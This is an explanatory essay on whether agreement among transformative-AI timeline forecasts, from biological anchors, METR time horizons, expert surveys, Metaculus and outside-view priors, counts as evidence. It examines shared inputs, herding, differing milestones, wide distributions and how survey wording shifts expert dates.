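# Is the Agreement Between AI Timeline Forecasts Evidence? Independence, Shared Inputs and Herding

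## What methods are used to forecast transformative AI, and why does it matter whether they agree?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, foundations and hobbyists have used quite different methods to forecast when it will arrive. Some compare computers with the human brain. Some extend the trend in what AI models can already do, some poll experts or pool the guesses of many forecasters, and some look only at how long people have been trying to build AI. The resulting dates have sometimes been close together. Whether that agreement is evidence that the dates are right depends on how the methods work and how much they have in common.

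Nobody has a ready test for whether AI has changed the world "as much as the industrial revolution", so each forecast uses a more definite event instead. One predicts when a single AI model could have that effect if many copies of it were running. Another predicts when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a third predicts when an AI company could do without its human programmers. These events could happen years apart, so two forecasts that give the same year may still disagree. Transformation also lags behind invention, because a system has no such effect until people adopt it, as Convergence Analysis points out in *Timelines to Transformative AI*.

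Careful forecasters usually give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives, rather than a single year. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance, and its spread is the distance between the earliest and latest dates the forecaster takes seriously. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090, while another gives 10% by 2040, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2050. Both medians are 2045, so the forecasts appear to agree if only the medians are reported. But the first person spreads 80% of the probability over sixty years, while the second puts it in a single decade, so they would give a government very different advice about 2035.

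### Five ways to arrive at a date

The method of biological anchors starts from the one known example of general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The brain suggests several answers to the first question, and they lie absurdly far apart. If training has to repeat the work of evolution since the first neurons, the bill is about 10^41 FLOP. If it only has to match what one brain does between birth and the age of 32, Cotra's figure is about 10^28. In between sit four anchors that assume a machine running at roughly the brain's speed and then ask how long its training would take:

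training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much data as a human takes in per second, about 10^16. P is the number of adjustable values in the model, and K and α describe how the need for data grows with P. H is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Because H multiplies everything else, a thousandfold increase in H increases the computation required for training a thousandfold. Cotra names H as her biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from one second to several years seemed plausible to her.

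Cotra put weights on the anchors, with 65% on the three that scale up present-day neural networks, and blended them into one distribution. She then projected how much computation developers could buy. According to a summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run grows until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. Effective compute is the computation used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a model trained on ten times the computation, with algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. The forecast date is when developers can afford the effective compute required. They were far from that point when Karnofsky described the method in plain language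 in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He put the cost at the time of training a model ten times the size of the brain on the slowest kinds of task at around a million trillion dollars.

Benchmark extrapolation extends trends in AI test results rather than relying on comparisons with the brain. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and most benchmarks are poor forecasting tools because models soon get nearly everything right, after which the scores can't show further progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wanted a measure that models would not max out so quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model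 works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

To measure it, Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which ranged from picking the right file name to projects of many hours. They paid skilled people to attempt most of them against the clock, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve:

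P(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success exactly when t equals h, so h is its 50% horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model in the set, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Across the set, the horizon doubled about every 207 days by release date.

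A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, the trend reaches a one-month horizon at the end of 2028, within the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave. But an AI that can do a month of coding is not yet transformative AI, so forecasting transformative AI also requires deciding what horizon would be enough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

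Expert surveys ask AI researchers for their forecasts. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of respondents was asked instead about the full automation of labour (FAOL), reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Either way, each person supplied three points, such as 10% in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in sixty. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The published "50%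 by" date is where the average curve reaches 50%, so it may differ from the typical respondent's date.

The inputs to a survey forecast are harder to identify than the inputs to a model, because nobody sees how respondents reached their numbers. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill or experience in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, adds that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

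Forecasting platforms and markets draw on people who choose to forecast. On Metaculus, the best-known platform, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question, and the site combines the entries. Each question specifies in advance what will count as an answer. The reward for accuracy is reputation, which users build through a public record. In a real-money market, a contract might pay one dollar if the milestone arrives by 2035. If it trades at 40 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a chance of about 40%, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. That incentive weakens when the payout is decades away, because the money could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. Reputation also becomes a weaker incentive, because users may wait a very long time to be proved right.

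In a review of timelines, Epoch AI classes platform forecasts as "judgment-based", along with the estimates of individuals and of small teams such as Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records. Forecasters make these estimates without an explicit formula and can use any model they have read about. A Metaculus user may well have seen Cotra's report, the latest survey and METR's graph before entering a forecast.

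Outside-view priors rely on how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not succeeded yet, and leave out nearly everything about how AI works. The leading example is Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors, which builds on a formula of Laplace's. After n failed attempts, the formula puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 1/(n + 2). If each year since the field was founded in 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of success in the following year is then 1 in 66, and the chance of at least one success by 2036 is about 20%. But the formula also gives a one-half chance of success in the first year, which is implausibly high. If that first chance is lowered to 1 in 100, the formula becomes 1/(n + 100), and the figure for 2036 falls to about 9%.

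Davidson tried many such starting points and different definitions of an attempt. If a year of one researcher's work counts as an attempt, for instance, attempts pile up much faster as the field grows. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* reports Davidson's central estimate for 2036 as 8%.

### Why agreement is persuasive, and what else could produce it

Transformative AI arrives only once, so none of these methods has a track record of predicting it. Comparing their forecasts with each other is one of the few checks left. The forecast date also matters in practice, since a government with ten years to prepare would do different things from one with forty. Convergence Analysis gathered several dozen predictions in early 2024 and found that most medians fell between 10 and 40 years ahead. It called this notable because the possible dates span centuries and some of the predictions come from models with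 very different assumptions, but it also cautioned against reading much into the similarity.

Thermometers illustrate why agreement between forecasting methods calls for caution. Suppose two thermometers both read 30 degrees, but the factory that made them printed the scale five degrees too high. The true temperature is 25, and a hundred more thermometers from that factory would also read 30. The second reading rules out a fault in the first thermometer alone, such as damage from being dropped, but it cannot reveal the fault they share. If the second thermometer were instead an electronic one of a different make, the misprinted scale would not affect it. If both then read 30, either the temperature is about 30 or two unrelated faults happen to have produced the same error. Statisticians call errors correlated when they tend to go in the same direction at the same time, and the stronger that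 tendency is between two methods, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides.

A rival explanation is a reason why forecasts would agree even if the date they agree on were wrong. There are four to test, and more than one may apply. Finding that one applies would mean that the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, not that the date is wrong.

Several methods of forecasting transformative AI rely on related trends, so if those trends are misleading, the methods will go wrong together. Biological anchors depend on trends in the price of computation and in spending on it. Benchmark extrapolation projects scores that rise partly because of growth in the same resources. Epoch AI thought it likely that most judgment-based forecasters also relied on recent progress in machine learning.

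Modellers have to choose the settings that the data do not fix. Cotra had to decide how much weight to give anchors that differ by thirteen powers of ten. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that in a more recent forecasting model, one uncertain setting could move the date at which AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049. A modeller with that much freedom, and a sense of which answers other people find reasonable, can end up near those answers without meaning to.

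Forecasters can also copy each other's numbers without using a model. They may herd, which means deliberately moving toward published forecasts instead of reporting what their own evidence suggests. Or a number they have already seen may influence their estimate without their noticing, which psychologists call anchoring (unrelated to the biological anchors). In either case, one opinion gets counted several times. Convergence Analysis raised this worry about its own collection of forecasts and admitted that it is extremely hard to tell which ones are repeats.

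Overlapping communities can produce the same result more slowly. People who read the same essays and work for the same funders can come to share assumptions that none of them think to question. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he compared different approaches to forecasting transformative AI in 2021, and he noted that many of the reports he relied on were the foundation's own, including Cotra's and Davidson's. Outside specialists had reviewed most of them, and he did not think readers should wait for a mature field of experts before acting. But he agreed with the complaint that the discussion was "too small, homogeneous and insular".

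## Do the forecasts in fact agree?

In 2021, some of the forecasts roughly agreed. Karnofsky put the main approaches into one table, and two that use quite different methods, the survey of AI researchers and Cotra's biological anchors, gave dates about five years apart. David Roodman's model, which projects the long-run growth of the world economy, gave a range that included both dates. Tom Davidson's outside-view prior gave a very different result.

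| Method (2021) | Milestone | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | about 2060 | before 2036 to after 2100 |
| Biological anchors | Developers can afford to train a transformative model | about 2055 | 2031 to after 2100 |
| Roodman's growth model | World economy grows more than 30% a year | 2043 to 2065 (a range) | – |
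| Davidson's outside-view prior | Transformative AI | after 2100 | 2044 to after 2100 |
| Karnofsky's own judgement | Transformative AI | about 2060 | before 2036 to after 2100 |

The 10% dates for the biological anchors and Davidson's prior come from Epoch AI's later review of timelines. The other limits follow from the probabilities that Karnofsky listed for 2036 and 2100.

Davidson's probabilities are much lower than the survey's, at 13% by 2060 compared with 50%, and reach only 20% by 2100. Karnofsky, however, counted only the survey and the biological anchors as probability estimates. He listed Davidson's prior and Roodman's model as angles on "the burden of proof", or how sceptical a reader should be before looking at AI in detail. This is partly reasonable, since people are supposed to move away from a prior once they look at the particulars. But someone who distrusts detailed models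 of AI has a reason to stay near the prior, and for that reader the table shows two methods agreeing and a third differing from them nearly fourfold for 2060.

Karnofsky himself made only modest claims about the match. He wrote that his own probabilities weren't "too far off" from those of AI researchers, but he saw signs that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about the matter. He also noted that slightly different survey questions had produced much later dates.

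Epoch AI found the same divide in a wider set of forecasts, most of them from 2022 or earlier. Inside-view models, which are based on specifics such as computing power and algorithms, had medians of 2052 (the biological anchors model) and 2064 (a model of when scientists could run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Outside-view models gave much later dates. Davidson's prior and a model of how often the world economy has jumped to a much more productive mode both had medians after 2100, and a model that extends the count of past AI discoveries in a straight line had a median after the year 3000. Five judgement-based forecasts had medians from 2039 to 2060.

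Epoch AI's staff then weighted the five models by how much they trusted each one, and the weighted average had a median of 2089. This average mostly reflects one model, the biological anchors. With half the weight and a 47% chance by 2050, it supplies more than four-fifths of the average's 27% chance by that year. The weighted average of the judgement-based forecasts had a median of 2045. Some of the 44-year gap between the two medians may come from the averaging method, because Epoch AI averaged probabilities for the models and odds for the judgements. It warned that the choice of method matters even more than the weights.

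### The forecasts of late 2026

Five years after Karnofsky's table, the medians run from 2027 to 2050. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered a harder milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. After METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, they all thought this second milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

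The latest dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting ordinary political and economic events) and others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers in the large 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by 2047. On Metaculus, nearly two thousand people had forecast each of two milestones, a "weakly general" AI and a general one, before the November updates.

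Several individuals give dates in between, including the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* and the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Ord also cites Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic of early dates, who expects remote work to be fully automated in 2045.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | 10th to 90th percentile, or middle half where marked |
|---|---|---|---|
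| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 to Apr 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Jan 2030 | Jun 2027 to Oct 2070 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | in 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | Sep 2027 | middle half: Sep 2026 to Nov 2029 |
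| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI | Nov 2030 | middle half: Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | middle half: 2027 to 2045 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 2029 to about 2126 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | a few years to centuries ahead |
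| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2047 | – |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | middle half: 2039 to 2065 |

The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AI will reach the milestone before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and doesn't reach 50% until sometime between 2050 and 2065.

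A five-year gap was small in 2021, when the two dates were 34 and 39 years away. In 2026 the AI Futures Project expects its milestone in about a year, while the panel expects its own in 24 years or more. Part of this gap arises because the panel answered six months before METR's estimate appeared. But people who had read the estimate still disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

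### Different events behind the same year

Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the milestones. Mowshowitz lists six that people may be forecasting, including a system with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, and the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Comparing only the dates in the tables above can therefore make forecasts seem to agree more than they do, or less.

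The two entries for 2047 refer to different milestones. The researchers of 2023 were forecasting high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The superforecasters' milestone leaves out physical work, requires success on only 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation, and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a human. This easier milestone should come earlier, so by giving the same year for it, the superforecasters of 2026 seem to expect slower progress than the researchers did. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters' milestone counts as reached only when more than half of the panel agrees that it has been, and agreement could lag behind the technology.

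Forecasters can give different dates and still expect the same future. Alexander expects that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but he gives only a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs within the following ten years. He would therefore put widespread automation of office work somewhere in the 2040s. Someone who names 2044 as the date when jobs are actually automated may fully agree with someone who names 2034 as the date when AI could do them.

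Even within a single survey, the expert panel's answers suggested different timelines. Besides dates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their dates for human-level professional work imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, a quarter of the 80% they gave for this century. Perhaps they believe that AI can matter as much as agriculture without first outperforming most professionals, or perhaps they didn't check one answer against the other.

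Metaculus's definition of general AI has a related problem. 80,000 Hours points out that it includes skills with robots, which have lagged behind other abilities, but doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could satisfy the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The gap of only ten months between Lifland's median for the Automated Coder and the later Metaculus median of November 2030 is therefore weak evidence that the two forecasts agree.

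Karnofsky addressed this difficulty in a 2021 footnote and didn't consider it a major issue. He argued that every milestone in his table was at least as demanding as the one he cared about, AI that can automate the work behind scientific and technological progress, so the listed probabilities were, if anything, too low for that milestone. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such AI may come within decades. But it doesn't do much to show that the methods agree, because correcting each row for its milestone could move one date by two years and another by fifteen.

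People can also disagree about timelines when they expect the same measurable progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it attributed the gap between Lifland and Erdil to disagreement over how much a given score reveals about progress towards replacing human workers. Two people could correctly forecast the same scores for the next five years and still be decades apart on transformative AI.

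### How surprising are close medians?

Even if the milestones matched, close medians would be weaker evidence than they seem, because most of these distributions are very wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that they should be wide, because well-informed people from different fields still disagree, and a forecaster who picks a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. Many of the forecasters are also very unsure themselves. In every estimate in Epoch AI's review, the dates for a 10% chance and a 90% chance are at least fifty years apart.

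Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates. In a forecast made before the November update, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would summarise it as "no idea when it will happen", and that this summary would mislead people less than "four years".

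Distributions like these overlap almost regardless of their medians. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 and finds a lot of common ground despite very different medians. In the August 2026 forecasts, Lifland's range for the Automated Coder extends to 2070, beyond the middle half of the expert panel's dates, although his median is twenty years earlier than the panel's. The overlap shows that the forecasters don't flatly contradict one another, but it would be hard for them to do so with distributions like these.

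Small changes in probability can also move the median of a wide distribution by many years. In Karnofsky's survey row, the probability rises from 20% in 2036 to 50% in 2060 and 70% in 2100. If it rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 40% in 2052 and 60% in 2080. The median would therefore have been 2080 instead of 2060 if the researchers had been ten percentage points less confident throughout, and 2052 if they had been ten points more confident. Ten points is a small difference of opinion on a question like this, so it took some luck for the survey's median to fall within five years of the biological anchors median, even if both methods were sound.

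A crude calculation gives the chance that medians would agree by luck. Suppose the medians were independent and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 80 years from 2021 to 2100. Two medians would then land within five years of each other with probability 1 − (75/80)², or about 12%. If forecasters would only have published dates between 2040 and 2070, the probability is 1 − (25/30)², or about 31%. Karnofsky's table compared four methods. With four medians spread over the full 80 years, the chance that at least one pair falls within five years is 1 − (65/80)⁴, or about 56%.

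A match among three methods would be much more impressive, because three medians scattered in the same way would all fall within five years of one another only about 1% of the time. But Roodman's entry in the table is a 22-year range, and a randomly placed date would fall inside it more than a quarter of the time.

Nearly all the forecasts Ord reviews do agree in their lopsided shape, with a peak in the fairly near future and a long tail. He suspects that much of the public dispute comes from people describing different parts of that shape. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, another replies that ten to twenty years is more likely, and on Ord's own distribution both are right.

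The obvious reply to Ord is that a forecaster with good new evidence can be less uncertain than people who haven't seen it. Kokotajlo's August range for the Automated Coder was only a little over three years wide. Whether such a narrow range was justified depends on how good his evidence was, which we can't judge from the breadth of everyone else's forecasts.

### What happened to the dates of 2021

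The forecasts that agreed in 2021 have since changed. According to 80,000 Hours, every group it reviewed shortened its estimates in recent years. The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Cotra's median moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years with the same model, as Epoch AI records, though partly because she lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the expert panel gave about a 40% chance of a different milestone by 2047, allowing for the chance that it never arrives this century.

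Metaculus forecasts moved the most. In 2020, its forecasters expected general AI around 2070. By early 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It moved later, to 2033, by February 2026, and then earlier again, to late 2030. The forecast for weakly general AI also moved earlier, at one point to January 2026, which The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described as about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. That date has passed, and forecasters now expect the milestone in September 2027, so at least one of the moves was too large.

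The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027.

In that August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated how capable an Automated Coder would need to be in three ways, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on revenue. To their surprise, all three gave similar dates, which they called a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, they calculated from METR's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even the most aggressive of their August model forecasts had given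 that less than a 4% chance by November. All three methods had fed into the model, and their agreement did not prevent it from badly underestimating the speed of progress. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder may still be right, since the surprise concerned the speed of progress and not the arrival of the milestone.

The same caution applies to the dates forecast in 2021. Transformative AI has not arrived, so 2055 could yet prove a better forecast than 2030, and the biological anchors forecast included a 10% chance of arrival by 2031. Forecasts should also change with new evidence, and news as large as the success of ChatGPT could shift the results of sound, unrelated methods in the same direction. But the agreement in 2021 can't have established the date very firmly if evidence from the next few years moved the researchers' and Cotra's forecasts by more than a decade and Metaculus's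 by about four decades.

Davidson's prior would have barely moved since 2020. In the simple version that starts from 1 in 100, the chance of success in the coming year was 1 in 164 then, and it falls to 1 in 170 after six more years without transformative AI.

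## How much do survey dates depend on the wording of the question?

The survey date in Karnofsky's 2021 table, about 2060, came from the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each of the first three rounds, AI Impacts worded the question about human-level AI in more than one way, and some wordings produced dates decades later than others.

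### How thousands of answers become one date

In 2016 and 2022 the team invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and got 352 and 738 respondents. For 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open it. The team paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

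The questions each person saw were chosen at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and 774 answered the one about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about occupations. Each person was also randomly assigned, in a separate draw, to answer in years or probabilities throughout the survey. Random groups of this size should have similar opinions, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions.

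The published 50% date comes from averaging everyone's fitted curves year by year. For example, if three people gave HLMI chances of 10%, 20% and 90% of arriving by 2040, the average for 2040 would be 40%.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

For HLMI, the respondents who named probabilities did so for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Someone with a settled opinion should give answers that fit the same probability curve whether asked for probabilities or for years.

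The groups described different curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the answers people typed in, before any curve-fitting. The medians of those answers were as follows.

| Chance that HLMI has arrived | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | more than 40 years |

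Respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI twice as far away as respondents who gave years for set probabilities. Among those who gave years, the typical respondent thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical respondent who gave probabilities put that chance at 30%.

Grace and colleagues report a slightly smaller gap, 17 years against 34, though the ratio is still two to one. The gap is smaller because they averaged curves instead of taking the median answer. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50% but the mean was about 55%, so the average curve reached 50% sooner.

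The effect also appeared when the question was about machines replacing retail salespeople rather than HLMI. The median respondent who named probabilities gave a 50% chance of this by 2043, but only about 15% of those who named years put the 50% date in 2043 or later.

The same pattern appeared in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This gives a date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

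### Tasks or occupations

The difference between tasks and occupations is much larger. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The order of the dates is also strange. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do the surgeon's job. FAOL should therefore arrive by the time HLMI does, or soon after.

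Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations may have been allowing for a war or some other catastrophe. But they would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain the whole gap. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, when the FAOL curve is still below 20%, so disruption would have to prevent automation in more than three-fifths of the cases in which it would otherwise have happened by then.

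Another possible cause is what people had been thinking about just before they answered. The FAOL group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. (The most popular category was computer and mathematical work, roughly the respondents' own field.) The HLMI group got no such list and may have given little thought to the hardest tasks.

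Other answers in the survey give some support for this. The survey also covered 39 particular tasks, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 50% date for that task was 27 years away, three years later than the date for machines doing *every* task. The date for every task should have been the later one, since it includes the mathematical problem. However, different people answered the two questions, and three years is a small difference on this scale.

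If this explanation is right, FAOL answers deserve more attention than they usually get, because the people who gave them had considered concrete cases first. The other explanations weigh against giving them more attention. Some people may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced everyone, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible. Others may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. In either case, they were forecasting something harder than HLMI, which would explain the later date.

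The average FAOL date, 2116, also represents its respondents rather poorly. Adamczewski plotted the chances that individuals gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 and found two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so the average falls between the two groups. He found no such split for HLMI.

### What happens when somebody else analyses the answers

Adamczewski also checked how much the published dates depend on the survey team's statistical methods. The team had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This type of curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three, and it sometimes misses badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers. The combined result hardly changed,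 because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of average matters more, because a few extreme answers can make the mean useless. Among people who named years, a few enormous answers pushed the mean for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The gap was smaller in an older survey, whose respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives their median 50% date for human-level AI as 2040 and the mean as 2081.

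Grace and colleagues avoid this by averaging probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Adamczewski used the median probability for each year. Suppose five people give an event chances of 0%, 0%, 10%, 95% and 100%. The mean is 41% and the median is 10%. If the third person changes 10% to 90%, the mean rises to 57%, but the median jumps to 90%. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, and when opinion is split it can depend on very few people in the middle. In this survey, using the median makes the combined forecast narrower, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean.

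His other change was to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the occupation answers to give both equal weight. The combined forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For either wording alone, his method gives nearly the same 50% date as the original method. The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes mainly from including the occupation answers.

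Whether to include the FAOL answers is debatable. If HLMI and FAOL are different events, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might say experts have no stable opinion to average. He replies that the survey team already merges the people who named years with the people who named probabilities, and those groups also disagree. He also thinks that reporting the results separately lets readers pick the one they like. He is only moderately confident that merging is right, so 2073 is better read as another defensible date than as a correction of 2047.

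Adamczewski would rather not publish a single year. For 2048, the middle half of his respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. The researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Which survey date agreed with the other methods?

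The survey date that fell within about five years of the biological anchors in 2021 was for HLMI. In the same 2016 survey, the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years later, after 2120. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, gives the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL as 100 years, or about 2116. If Karnofsky had put that number in his table, the survey would have been about sixty years away from the biological anchors, with a median after 2100, like Davidson's outside-view prior.

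The 2023 survey allows a fuller comparison, because by then Cotra had revised her own median to 2040.

| Date from the 2023 survey | Year of 50% chance | Years after Cotra's 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, people who named years | 2040 | 0 |
| HLMI, both wordings | 2047 | 7 |
| HLMI, people who named probabilities | 2057 | 17 |
| Tasks and occupations, Adamczewski's method | 2073 | 33 |
| FAOL | 2116 | 76 |

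So the same survey answers could be reported as matching the biological anchors exactly or as differing from them by 76 years, depending on which wording is used. The gap between the two HLMI wordings, 17 years here and 20 in the raw medians, is three to four times the five years that separated the methods in 2021. The gap between tasks and occupations is about fourteen times those five years. A difference of five years is too small for this survey to measure, so a match that close is little evidence of whether the researchers and the biological anchors agree.

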